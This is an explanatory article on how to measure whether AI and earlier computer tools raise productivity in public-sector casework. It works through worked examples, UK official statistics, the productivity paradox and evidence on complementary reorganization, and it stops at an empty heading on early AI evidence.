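# Measuring whether AI tools improve bureaucratic work

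## What counts as an improvement in bureaucratic work

Bureaucratic work is rule-bound office work on cases, documents and correspondence. Most of it happens in public agencies, where officials register applications, gather evidence, apply rules, record their decisions and reasons, and handle objections. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many of these officials have begun to use generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, to draft letters and summarize files. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. Of these workers, 68% had used generative AI at work, and 79% of users thought AI had made them more productive.

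Measuring whether AI tools make government work better raises a problem that predates chatbots. Economists and statisticians have long disagreed about what a public office produces, let alone how much it produces.

### One claim and five kinds of effect

The example here is an invented office that decides disability benefit claims, with invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. At intake, a clerk checks that the claim form is complete and opens a file. During fact-finding, a caseworker writes to the claimant's doctor, looks up earnings records, may phone the claimant about an inconsistent date, and then waits for replies. Once the evidence is in, the caseworker drafts a letter with the reasons, and an official with the legal authority makes the decision. A second official may review it, as part of a routine sample or because the claimant has objected. A claimant who still disagrees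 can appeal to a tribunal, which may send the file back to the office.

Suppose all this takes five hours of staff time, spread over ten weeks, and that drafting accounts for forty minutes. If the office buys a tool that cuts drafting to twenty minutes, it halves the time for that task but saves less than 7% of the staff time on the claim. It takes almost nothing off the ten weeks, because the office spends most of them waiting for the doctor.

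Reports on such tools often run together five effects:

- use: how many staff open the tool, and how often
- task time: the minutes a person spends on one task, such as drafting the letter
- output: how many claims the office decides in a month
- quality: how often decisions are wrong, how many fall on appeal, and whether two caseworkers with the same facts reach the same answer
- what the service costs, and how long the public waits for it

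Greater use of an AI tool need not shorten tasks, and shorter tasks need not raise output. Staff can use a tool every day and spend the minutes it saves on checking its drafts. If they do finish faster, they may spend the extra time on email or a closer reading of the next file. Even a caseworker who spends all of it on new claims cannot decide those that are waiting for doctors' replies. Only 29% of the AI users surveyed by Esnaashari and colleagues said that AI had raised what their employers expect of them, which hints that time savings have not led to matching gains in output. This evidence is weak because the respondents came from a paid online panel and reported on themselves.

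Faster work can also lower quality. If a benefits office decides 50,000 claims a year, saving twenty minutes on each frees about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. Suppose the quicker decision letters explain less, so that appeals rise from 5% of decisions to 8%. At eight hours each, the 1,500 extra appeals would take 12,000 hours, most of the time saved. If the tribunal does most of that extra work, the benefits office can report the full saving in good faith.

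Productivity is output, adjusted for quality, divided by the labour or total resources used to produce it. Saved minutes are an input to that calculation, and they become a realized saving only when they lead to more or better output, shorter waits or lower cost. Until then, the 16,700 hours saved have not benefited claimants or taxpayers.

Even a realized saving may have nothing to do with the tool. Crediting it to the tool requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, based on a comparison group or an earlier baseline. If the office decides 10% more claims in the year after the software arrives, the increase could be due to temporary staff or easier claims. The mix of claims changed, for example, when the UK moved people onto Universal Credit, a single payment that replaces six older benefits. Simpler claims generally moved first, according to the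 UK's Office for National Statistics, so an office's early and later Universal Credit caseloads would not have been comparable.

A capability gain is a stricter standard than a saving because it requires a lasting rise in what the agency can deliver at a given cost and quality. An office can realize a saving for a year because of three enthusiastic employees and lose it when they change jobs. An office that is building a lasting gain may look worse at first, while its staff learn the tool and rewrite procedures. Economists call this dip and the later recovery the productivity J-curve. An agency under orders to show progress can report its number of licences, but this is compliance theater if the work doesn't improve.

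### Output without a price

For a firm, prices largely determine what counts as an improvement. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's independent review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) explains why. In a competitive market, a rival who can make the same thing more cheaply pushes the price down, and a buyer who expects more benefit from it bids the price up. The price settles at a level that equals both the cost of production plus a margin and the benefit the buyer expects, so it gives statisticians a fair idea of the value.

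A benefits office charges nothing, and its claimants can't go elsewhere. It also isn't obvious what the office produces. A correct refusal is as much part of its output as a payment, though the person refused is unlikely to be grateful. Claimants are entitled to a hearing, to reasons, and to the same treatment as others in their position, all of which takes staff time. If a new procedure means staff no longer phone claimants about odd dates on their forms, the office gets faster partly by producing less, but a count of decisions would show only the gain in speed.

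Measuring outcomes instead creates a different problem, because many things besides the service affect them. The Productivity Institute, a UK research body, gives the example of schools, where pupils' results depend on home life, mental well-being and motivation as well as teaching, so adjusting for results can give a school too much credit. In a benefits office, the rate of overpayment can rise because more claimants lie, even if the caseworkers are no worse at their jobs.

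### Valuing output at cost

Public services make up about a fifth of the UK's gross domestic product, so the statisticians who compile the national accounts have to estimate the value of their output. Traditionally, they used the cost of the inputs. *How to Measure Government Productivity* (ab Iorwerth, 2006) points out that this imposed zero productivity growth on the whole government sector, because output divided by input was one every year by definition, even if the work improved. Adding a notional profit margin doesn't solve the problem, as the 2025 review explains, because productivity would then depend on the margin the statistician chose.

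In the benefits office example, 100 staff decide 50,000 claims in the first year, at a staff cost of £5m. In the second year, with rates of pay unchanged, 80 staff decide the same number of claims, of the same kind and equally well, at a staff cost of £4m.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Cost | £5m | £4m | −20% |
| Output, valued at cost | £5m | £4m | −20% |
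| Productivity, with output at cost | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Output, as claims decided | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0% |
| Claims decided per worker | 500 | 625 | +25% |

Under the cost convention, the office now does a fifth less work and is no more efficient than before. Measured by the number of claims processed, its output is unchanged and output per worker has risen 25%. Only the second description would make sense to the office's manager.

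The 25% rise overstates the improvement if software produced it, because it leaves out the cost of the software. If the tool costs £500,000 a year, the office spends £4.5m in total, and the number of claims decided per pound rises by 11%. ONS productivity figures likewise count bought-in goods and services and wear on capital as well as labour.

### What changed after the Atkinson Review

In the late 1990s the UK began to measure government output by direct counts of activity instead of cost, but with few agreed principles. In 2003 the National Statistician asked the Oxford economist Sir Tony Atkinson to supply them. *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005) recommended that statisticians treat government output as nearly as possible like market output. It said they should count what a service does and adjust the count for quality, crediting the service only for what it adds to the outcome.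 Atkinson also wanted independent evidence to check the results against, since he didn't trust a single number on its own. Patterson (2009), an account of how far the ONS had carried out the recommendations, estimated that better measurement had added 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005.

The 2025 review uses an example to show why measures of output should be adjusted for quality. A factory makes one good brick in one period and two broken ones in the next. Nobody will pay for a broken brick, so output has fallen to zero even though the number of bricks has doubled. A benefits office that issues twice as many decisions, half of them unlawful, is in a similar position, except that it has no paying customers to reject the bad ones.

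For benefits offices, the ONS counts claims and caseload for each benefit and, for most benefits, weights them by unit cost, so that a complicated benefit counts for more than a simple one. It then adjusts output in proportion to correctness, which is 100% minus the sum of the overpayment and underpayment rates. For example, when 2% of spending is overpaid and 2% underpaid, correctness is 96%. If the smaller workforce in the worked example lets correctness slip from 96% to 90%, output falls by about 6% and the gain per worker shrinks from 25% to 17%. Correctness would have to fall below 77% to cancel the gain entirely, and a claimant who relies on the benefit to pay the rent might give errors more weight than that. Waiting time and appeals aren't part of the benefits formula, although the ONS does allow for waiting times in planned hospital treatment and for delay in the criminal courts.

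Cost weights cause a subtler problem that bears directly on automation. When one Universal Credit file replaced several older ones, a cost-weighted index would have recorded the cheaper file as less output, even if the claimant got the same money. The same would happen if 10,000 of the office's 50,000 claims moved to an automated route that costs £20 a claim, where a caseworker costs £100. If statisticians treated the two routes as separate activities and weighted each by its own cost, output would fall from £5m to £4.2m. Spending would fall by the same amount, so measured productivity would not change, just as under the old convention. The ONS avoided this for Universal Credit by weighting benefits by the money they deliver. The review recommends that it consider equal weights wherever two services have the same value but different costs.

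### What the UK figures show

The most commonly quoted figure for productivity growth before AI is 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019, which Esnaashari and colleagues take from a 2025 ONS publication. It may already be out of date. In March 2025 the ONS reported that methods from the new review had raised its growth estimates for that period, and it now puts average growth in the decade to 2019 at 0.7% a year. Productivity then fell sharply in the pandemic. The latest full annual estimates, published in March 2026, show that it rose 1.4% in 2023 but was still 4.1% below its 2019 level.

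Only provisional figures exist for more recent periods. In its latest release, of 6 November 2026, the ONS estimates that productivity rose 0.7% in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025, leaving it 2.9% below 2019, and that it rose 0.3% in the year to June 2026. The ONS had estimated growth for 2025 at 0.6% in May and at 0.9% in the August bulletin of *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026), before lowering it to 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval for that year, a guide to how far the final figure might differ, runs from −1.9% to 2.9%. The provisional series also holds quality at its 2023 level, because data on quality arrive about two years late, so if officials had used AI to make faster but worse decisions in 2025, these figures would show an improvement.

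Very little of this concerns bureaucratic work, because healthcare and education dominate the total. Benefits administration accounts for 1.5% of the spending and tax administration for 0.7%, so a 10% rise in the productivity of both would lift the national figure by about 0.2 points, far inside the margin of error. The ONS measured 61.9% of output directly in 2023. For the rest, which includes passports, visas, asylum decisions and the general administration of ministries, it still assumes that output grows in line with inputs. Inputs to immigration and citizenship services rose 20.6% in 2023, mostly because of demand for asylum services, including accommodation, so measured output also rose 20.6%. If a visa office used AI to halve the staff time per application, its measured productivity would not change.

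The ONS does have a usable count for benefits administration, where productivity rose 10.6% in 2023 to 18.1% above its 2019 level. According to the ONS, inputs fell 7.4%, probably because offices kept fewer temporary staff, while output grew 2.4%, largely because claimants transferred from the older benefits to Universal Credit. An agency that had introduced an AI tool that January could have mistaken these gains for the tool's effect.

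The United States doesn't appear to publish anything comparable now. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics measured the productivity of federal agencies for the years 1967 to 1994 and then closed the programme. The national accounts still value general government output at cost, so if an office went from 100 staff to 80 and still decided 50,000 claims, the accounts would show its output falling by a fifth.

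## What earlier computers did for firms and government agencies

Firms and governments began putting computers into offices in large numbers in the 1960s, and economists have argued ever since about how much the machines raised productivity. Some output went uncounted, and it was hard to know how the offices would have performed without computers. Claims about AI now face the same problems, but economists have had several decades to study the effects of earlier computers.

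### The productivity paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the productivity paradox. American firms had been buying computers for about three decades, but for much of that time total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, had barely grown. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts its growth at 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

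Productivity looked worst in offices. Stephen Roach, an economist at the bank Morgan Stanley, calculated that US output per production worker grew 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per "information worker" fell 6.6%. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, gave reasons to distrust such comparisons. If a firm replaces two truck drivers with one clerk who runs a scheduling program, its output per office worker falls even though the firm has become more productive. Any gains from information technology (IT) would also have been hard to detect in national totals. The country's stock of IT was worth about 10% of annual output. At a 20% return, it would have raised output by 2% over the thirty years it took to build up, or roughly 0.06% a year, which is too little to distinguish from the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

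This arithmetic explains why a gain could have gone undetected, but doesn't show that there was one. Studies of particular industries had also found little gain. Brynjolfsson sorted the possible reasons into four groups, each with its own prediction.

If mismeasurement was the problem, computers had raised output in ways that statisticians missed, such as speed, variety and convenience. Measured gains should then appear only where output is easy to count, which fits the contrast between factories and offices. Cash machines let people withdraw money at midnight, a convenience the statistics did not count. They also led people to write fewer cheques, which could be recorded as a fall in banks' productivity.

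If lags explained the poor early results, firms were paying for equipment, training and mistakes at the start and would benefit later. The later gains should then be large enough to make up for the early losses. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that the strongest effects of IT on how firms were organized took two to three years to appear.

If the explanation is redistribution, firms used computers to take customers from their rivals, for instance through better market research, without adding to the industry's output. Individual firms should then show gains that disappear in the totals. If the explanation is mismanagement, there should be no gain at either level, because managers who can't tell whether the last system paid off buy another, add it to the old procedures without changing them, and let the saved time go unused.

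Brynjolfsson suspected that measurement problems accounted for most of the gap. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, was less convinced. Poor measurement can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse or if the badly measured industries grow, and neither had happened on nearly the necessary scale. Either change would also have been gradual, whereas productivity growth fell abruptly after 1973.

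Most of this carries over to public agencies. Redistribution seems to be an exception, since a benefits office has no rivals, but an office can still shift work to others. If an online form makes claimants type in details that a clerk used to enter, the office's output per worker rises even though the work has only moved to the claimants.

### Firms in the 1990s and the national revival

Firms differ in how much they spend on computers, so economists could learn more by comparing firms than by looking at a national total. They usually estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its labour, ordinary capital and computers, and shows how much extra output goes with a little more of each. The first results were discouraging. A 1988 study of 60 business units estimated the contribution of IT at about zero. A 1990 study of all US manufacturing estimated that an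 extra dollar spent on IT brought in about 80 cents of value.

Later work, with newer and better data, reached the opposite conclusion. *The Output Contributions of Computer Equipment and Personnel* (Lichtenberg, 1993) used data on firms' computing equipment and staff from 1988 to 1991. It estimated that the two together accounted for about 21% of output but received only about 10% of the income that went to capital and labour. Those percentages should be roughly equal if computers brought no higher return than a firm's other spending. *Paradox Lost?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, 1996) also reported high returns, using data from 367 large firms.

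Results like these are hard to reconcile with general mismanagement, but redistribution could easily explain them, because a firm that wins customers from its rivals also records more output. The same results would arise if well-run firms bought more computers, or if the estimated gain from computers included gains from the retraining and new procedures that firms spent heavily on at the same time.

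US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve had argued in 1994 that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to matter much. By 2000 they attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to the making and use of IT, and many economists considered the paradox solved. After 2004 growth fell back to roughly its old rate, although firms kept buying computers.

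An agency can hope to gain only from using computers, but a good part of the national productivity revival came from the industries that make them. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) separated the two effects. It ranked 387 US manufacturing industries by the share of their investment that went to computers and tracked their output per worker from 1980 to 2009. Industries one standard deviation more computer-intensive than the average gained about 10% per decade relative to others. Without the 28 industries that make computers and related equipment, the difference was only a few per cent at its peak in the late 1990s and had disappeared by 2009.

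They also found that output per worker rose in computer-intensive industries in the late 1990s because output fell relative to other industries while employment fell faster. An industry that loses 10% of its output and 20% of its workers, for example, records a 12.5% rise in output per worker. The fall in output is odd if computers were cutting costs, since cheaper production should let an industry sell more. Unmeasured improvements in quality might explain a fall in price-adjusted output, but they can't explain why the unadjusted dollar value of sales also fell.

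Acemoglu and colleagues found larger gains in output per worker when they measured technology by plants' use of 17 advanced manufacturing techniques instead of by computer spending, but these gains also stopped around 1999 and came with falling output. Their data cover only factories, leaving out banks, insurers and government, where most office computing took place. The safest reading is that some firms gained a great deal, computer makers gained most, and the effect on everyone else was smaller and shorter-lived than people believed in 2000.

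### The comparison with electricity

Economists who thought the gains from computers were merely late could point to the dynamo, the generator that made electric power practical. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compares the two technologies. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, and by 1900 dynamos were a familiar sight, but their effect did not yet show in productivity statistics. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899 and about 11% in 1904. They did not supply more than half until the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity surged.

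The delay came from how factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. When owners switched to electricity, they at first installed a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger savings came when each machine had its own small motor. Machines no longer had to stand in line beneath a shaft, so a firm could arrange them in the order the work required, in a lighter building on a single floor. This usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would demolish an existing one that was still sound.

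David describes 1980s office computing in a similar way. Personal computers running general-purpose software displaced systems built for particular jobs, such as dedicated word processors. Staff produced more and better-looking reports, but firms did little to reorganize the work of whole groups around the new machines.

Triplett thought the comparison with electricity was misleading because computing power became more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, while electricity had no comparable fall in price in its first decades. Cheap computing replaced mechanical calculators almost at once, whereas a mill with a working water wheel had no reason to convert to electricity. If computers replaced old equipment so much faster, there is less reason to expect the same forty-year wait.

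David answered that small motors and computers had spread at the same pace. Small motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services that firms got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. The match is weaker than it looks because David's figures for computers stopped in 1992, and the 1997 value is an extrapolation from the slower growth of 1990 to 1992. Up to 1992, computers' share had grown by about 31% a year.

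Estimates of electricity's effect have also come down. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of small motors. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, ran a similar regression on new productivity estimates and a larger set of industries. They found a smaller effect than David's in the 1920s and none from electric motors in the 1930s. Including the gains of the electrical industries themselves, they credit electricity with 0.23 of the 1.63 percentage points of annual total factor productivity growth in the 1920s, or 14%. That is a share of growth in the whole private economy, so it doesn't directly contradict David's figure for manufacturing, but on this estimate electricity was one cause among many. Most of the productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 came from a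 wide range of industries, including farming and construction. Between 1974 and 2012, by contrast, 54% came from the industries that produced information and communications technology, according to an estimate that Bakker and colleagues cite.

The history of electricity shows that a useful technology can go decades without much visible effect on productivity, but it can't show whether a given technology is in that position. Five years in, a technology that will raise productivity after twenty looks the same as one that never will, and David himself wrote that the gains were not guaranteed.

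### Computers in public agencies

Lehr and Lichtenberg (1996) could study government directly because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still measured the output of federal agencies in those years. In *Computer Use and Productivity Growth in Federal Government Agencies, 1987 to 1992*, they matched the Bureau's figures on output per employee in 44 agencies with a market research firm's records of the computers each agency owned. Using a production function, they estimated an output elasticity for computers of 0.06, which means that an agency with 10% more computing equipment produced about 0.6% more. They judged that computers had earned a better return than other kinds of capital and that the productivity paradox did not hold for the public sector, but warned that the results were not conclusive.

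Agencies that bought more computers also raised pay faster, probably because they were hiring more skilled people, who raise output with or without a computer. Lehr and Lichtenberg controlled for growth in pay in the version published in 1998 and still found a strong positive relationship.

Garicano and Heaton (2010), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed American police departments from 1987 to 2003. Acquiring more IT did not by itself reduce crime or increase the share of reported crimes that departments solved. Garicano and Heaton had noted in a 2007 draft that departments that acquired more IT did become more complex organizations and employed more highly educated officers.

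Some of the apparent failure came from how productivity was measured. Computers make it easier to record crimes, so a police department with a new system can report more crime even if no more has occurred, and its productivity seems to fall. Similarly, if new software finds overpayments that a benefits office used to miss, the office's recorded error rate rises, and an official figure that adjusts output for correctness falls.

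IT did go with better results in police departments that combined it with particular management practices. The best-known example is Compstat, which the New York police introduced in 1994. Senior officers meet regularly to review recent crime figures, and local commanders have to explain what they are doing about them. The meetings give commanders a reason to act on the figures that the computers supply. Economists call spending on such changes complementary investment. The finding is plausible, though a police chief who adopts Compstat may well be making other improvements at the same time.

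*Do CIO IT Budgets Explain Bigger or Smaller Governments?* (Min-Seok Pang, Ali Tafti and Mayuram Krishnan, 2016) compared the budgets of US states' chief information officers, who run government computing, with the states' total spending. An extra dollar in the IT budget was associated with a reduction of as much as $3.49 in overall spending. A return that large is a reason for caution, because a legislature determined to cut costs might spend more on IT and less on everything else in the same year, which would make the cuts look like a result of the computers. Lower spending is also a saving only if services hold up, and a state can spend less by closing offices.

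### What the agency studies can show about cause

The agencies, or whoever set their budgets, decided how many computers to buy, so the computers weren't assigned at random, and the reasons for buying them may also have affected the results. An agency with a rising workload may get more money for computers and process more cases with the staff it has. A capable new director may order a new system and rewrite the procedures in the same year.

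Researchers can deal with part of this by following the same agencies over several years, which removes the effect of differences that don't change, such as some agencies having simpler cases than others. Garicano and Heaton also tried several ways to account for the possibility that a department's circumstances determined its IT purchases, and their results held. None of this fully removes the effect of something else that changes at the same time as the computers. Such studies are therefore safest for ruling claims out. If computers reliably raised police productivity however departments used them, sixteen years of data should have shown some sign of it, apart from the distortion in recorded crime.

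The data are often too crude to separate the effects of different technologies. *Police department investments in information technology systems* sets out how different technologies should affect different kinds of police work. For example, a system that helps officers respond to calls should not have the same effects as one for preventing crime. Its statistical analysis could not test these expectations because even the best available data lacked enough detail on how departments used the technology. An agency that records only how many AI licences it holds will have the same difficulty.

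### A randomized rollout in India

Randomization prevents the problem. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which was changing how it paid people on a public employment scheme and a pension scheme. Under the new system, recipients had a smartcard linked to their fingerprints and collected their money from a village agent. The researchers arranged for a random draw to decide which of 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, would get the system first.

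After two years, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts went through the new system. Even so, workers on the employment scheme got their wages sooner and spent about 22 fewer minutes, or a fifth less time, collecting each payment. Their earnings from the scheme rose by about 24% although the government spent no more on it, because leakage, the gap between what the government paid out and what workers received, fell by about 41%. The order in which subdistricts got the system was random, so new management or better weather in the early ones is unlikely to explain differences this large.

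The time workers saved was worth about as much as the system cost to run, before counting any reduction in theft. None of it was officials' time, so an evaluation that counted only staff time would have missed the main benefits.

In the trial, however, the state changed both the technology and who handed over the money, so the comparison between subdistricts can't separate the effect of the fingerprint reader from that of the new agents. Paying a fixed sum to the right person is also simpler than deciding whether someone qualifies for it, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of tools that help officials draft documents or make judgments.

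### Digital courts in England and Wales

Most government computing projects have no comparison group, so outsiders have to judge them against the promises made for them. Between 2016 and 2025, a reform programme in the courts service of England and Wales moved criminal, civil, family and tribunal work onto digital systems. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, reports in its overview *Ministry of Justice 2024-25* (2025) that the programme introduced 14 digital services and saved less than the £2.3 billion forecast in 2019.

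Falling short of a forecast is weaker evidence against the programme than it seems, because a forecast doesn't show what would have happened without the programme. If the 2019 figure was too optimistic, the programme could have missed it and still saved a lot. Demand for the courts was also rising, so staff may have spent some of the time saved by online forms on additional cases. On the other hand, some of the savings might have come without the reform. The number of services introduced doesn't help answer these questions, since courts can easily put bad processes online too.

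The NAO thinks the courts, especially the Crown Court, which hears the most serious criminal cases, could finish more cases per day of hearings. It recommends reducing the number of ineffective trials, which don't go ahead on the day and have to be rescheduled. Electronic case files save clerks time, but they don't help much when a witness or barrister fails to turn up.

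## Why gains from new tools may depend on reorganizing the work

American police departments got better results from computers when they also adopted particular management practices. Economists have a general theory of such complementary investment, in which the return on a technology depends on what else the organization changes, such as its procedures, its training or which staff may make decisions.

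### Two changes that are worth more together

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the idea its standard form. Their 1990 paper *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* modelled the shift from mass production to flexible factories, in which firms changed their equipment, strategy and organization together. *Complementarities and Systems* later used the same reasoning to interpret Japanese companies.

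Two changes are complements when doing one raises the return to the other. Let F(t, r) be an office's output, where t is 1 if it has the tool and 0 if not, and r is 1 if it has reorganized the work and 0 if not. The tool and the reorganization are complements if

F(1,1) − F(0,1) > F(1,0) − F(0,0)

The left side is what the tool adds in an office that has reorganized, and the right side is what it adds in one that hasn't. The left side minus the right is the interaction. With invented numbers:

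| | Old procedures | Reorganized work | Gain from reorganizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 103 | 3 |
| Tool | 102 | 115 | 13 |
| Gain from the tool | 2 | 12 | Interaction: 10 |

If the two effects simply added up, the office with both changes would produce 105. It produces 115, so the interaction is 10.

Even a large, properly randomized pilot that hands out licences and changes nothing else will estimate a gain of only 2, from 100 to 102, because no office in it has reorganized. That estimate is right for an agency that plans to keep its old procedures, but it badly understates the gain from changing both. An agency can also overstate the tool's effect. If it buys the tool, reorganizes in the same year and compares itself with the year before, it will see a gain of 15 and may credit all of it to the tool, although reorganizing alone would have produced 3 of the 15.

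Costs make this harder. Suppose the tool costs the equivalent of 4 units of output a year and the reorganization costs 5. After costs, either change alone loses 2 units, while both together gain 6. A careful manager who tries one change at a time will abandon each one. If one director buys software and another sets procedures, each can judge their own project correctly and the agency still misses the gain. Milgrom and Roberts needed mathematics that could handle such jumps, because a search by small steps can stop at the old arrangement.

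### Bottlenecks in casework

In casework, the most likely reason for such an interaction is a bottleneck. A licence renewal, for example, might take two hours of staff work, 40 minutes of it drafting, and 30 days from start to finish, mostly waiting. A tool that halves drafting time would save 17% of the labour and, as with the disability claim, almost none of the wait. Even a tool that drafted instantly would save at most a third of the labour.

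The public may not benefit from the 17% time saving either. Suppose caseworkers do 100 minutes of the two hours of work on each case, and an official with the legal authority to decide does the other 20. The office has five caseworkers and one such official, who all work seven hours a day. The caseworkers can prepare 21 cases a day, and the official can decide 21. With the tool, the caseworkers spend 80 minutes on each case and can prepare 26 a day, but the official can still decide only 21. The office decides no more cases than before, and the queue of drafts awaiting a decision grows by about five a day.

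If the office also lets caseworkers decide simple renewals, all six people can share all the work. At 100 minutes a case, they finish 25 cases a day, a rise of 20%. Without the tool, the same reorganization would not raise output, because six people taking 120 minutes a case would still finish 21 a day. The whole gain comes from combining the tool with the reorganization. It depends on having enough applications to fill the time and on the caseworkers deciding as well as the official did.

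The office can shorten the wait without AI. If it asks for two documents in succession and each takes 12 days to arrive, asking for both on the first day would cut the case from 30 days to 18. An office that made this change in the month it introduced a drafting tool could easily credit the tool with the 40% reduction.

### Evidence from firms

The best-known test, *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002), compared large American firms and found that computers, reorganized work, and new products and services reinforced one another. The working paper of the same title reports the sizes of these effects. It scored several hundred firms on how far they had decentralized decisions to staff, for instance through self-managing teams or by letting workers set the pace and method of their work. It then split the firms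 roughly in half by how much computing they had, and again by this score, and compared the groups' output for a given amount of labour and capital. It repeated the comparison with workforce skill in place of decentralization.

| Computers combined with | Neither | Computers only | The other change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized decisions | 0 | +0.2% | +0.4% | +6.6% |
| Skilled staff | 0 | −3.2% | −2.9% | +4.2% |

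Firms with many computers but centralized decisions did no better than firms with neither. Adding computers without skilled staff seems to have been worse than changing nothing, but the standard errors are about two percentage points, so the two negative figures could easily be due to chance.

One objection is that prosperous firms both buy computers and hire good people. Bresnahan and colleagues reply that, if prosperity explained the results, firms with only one of the two would outperform firms with neither, and they don't. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't address firms whose managers know that both changes will pay in their particular circumstances. Athey and Stern, in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, showed that under some conditions several different tests of complementarity are biased in the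 same direction, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The sample was also small. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, which uses data on 6,542 workplaces, notes that the main estimates in the 2002 paper come from 250 firms.

American productivity pulled ahead of Europe's after 1995, mostly in industries that use IT heavily, such as retail and wholesale, although European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices. If the reason was how American firms are run, their branches in Britain should also do better with computers. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) tested this by comparing more than 11,000 British establishments outside finance between 1995 and 2003. In the IT-intensive industries, doubling an establishment's IT capital was associated with 4.9% higher productivity if an American multinational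 owned it, and 1.2% if anyone else did. There was no such difference in other industries.

Bloom and colleagues looked at establishments before they changed hands and found no sign that American firms were simply buying the British ones that were already good with computers. The return on IT rose after an American takeover, but only in the second and third years, as one would expect if new owners need time to reorganize. The takeover sample is fairly small, and the before-and-after difference is significant only at the 10% level.

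Bloom and colleagues then looked for an explanation in 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers had telephoned managers and asked open questions about hiring, promotion, rewards and poor performers, without telling them that the answers were being scored. Firms with higher scores got more out of their computers. After allowing for this, the extra return in American-owned firms fell by more than half, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other kinds of management, such as target-setting, did not seem to affect how much firms got out of IT.

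This is the strongest evidence for the theory among these studies, but it is not an experiment, since nobody assigned management practices at random. Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, came closer to an experiment by using differences in income tax between regions of Canada. A steeply progressive tax takes more of a bonus, so it discourages performance pay for a reason that has little to do with how well a firm is run. They found evidence that performance pay and decentralized decisions are complements. Both are management practices rather than technologies, so the study supports the general theory more than its application to office tools.

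### Intangible capital

Most of what a firm has to build around its computers is intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned procedures and trained staff. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) describe what happened without these assets at a medical products manufacturer they call MacroMed. The firm bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. Its workers had learned on the old equipment that stopping a machine to change products wasted money, so they rarely changed products on the new machines, which were flexible enough to run almost exactly like the old ones. Management eventually moved the machines to a new site with young, hand-picked employees. Productivity rose so much that management had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in, though hand-picked employees might have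 done better with any machines.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt use share prices to estimate how much intangible capital accompanies computers. Between 1987 and 1994, a dollar of ordinary capital added about a dollar to a large American firm's market value, while a dollar of IT capital was associated with $5 to $20. They infer that the typical firm had built up $4 to $19 of intangible assets for each dollar of IT. Part of that could instead be the value investors put on good management, if well-run firms also buy more computers. Even at $4, IT would make up only a fifth of the combined investment.

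They also report that the measured benefit of computers is roughly equal to their cost when comparing changes over one year, and two to eight times larger over longer periods. Reorganization that takes several years would produce this pattern, but so would errors in firms' yearly records of computer spending, which distort short-run comparisons more than long-run ones.

Accounts usually treat investment in reorganizing work as a running cost. If a licensing office spends 2,000 hours rewriting its procedures, those hours count against this year's productivity, although the procedures may last a decade. This is one source of the early dip in the productivity J-curve.

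### Why agencies find it hard to reorganize

A firm that wants caseworkers to decide simple cases can usually tell them to. In a public licensing office, the law may specify which official decides, or give applicants a fixed period to comment before a refusal. Only the legislature can remove these requirements, and it may be right to keep them, since the comment period protects applicants.

Job grades are another obstacle. If only staff in a higher pay grade can make decisions, the office has to regrade its caseworkers before giving them that power, often after negotiating with their union. Civil service rules also tend to restrict the practices that Bloom and colleagues found to matter most, such as promoting on performance and removing poor performers.

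Annual budgets make it easier to buy a tool than to reorganize the work around it. Software licences fit into one year's spending, whereas a reorganization costs money and disrupts work now and may not bring benefits until the third year, when the funding has gone elsewhere and perhaps the director has left. Old data systems can then limit the tool's usefulness. If the tool can't read the licence register, a caseworker has to copy the details across by hand and copy the result back.

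Managers' willingness to reorganize also depends on who keeps the savings. If the finance ministry cuts next year's budget by whatever the office saved this year, the manager gets no reward for the trouble of reorganizing. Staff who expect savings to lead to job cuts have little reason to point them out. Managers in large private companies can face the same problem, but the owners want the savings and can pay people to find them.

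### Early evidence on AI

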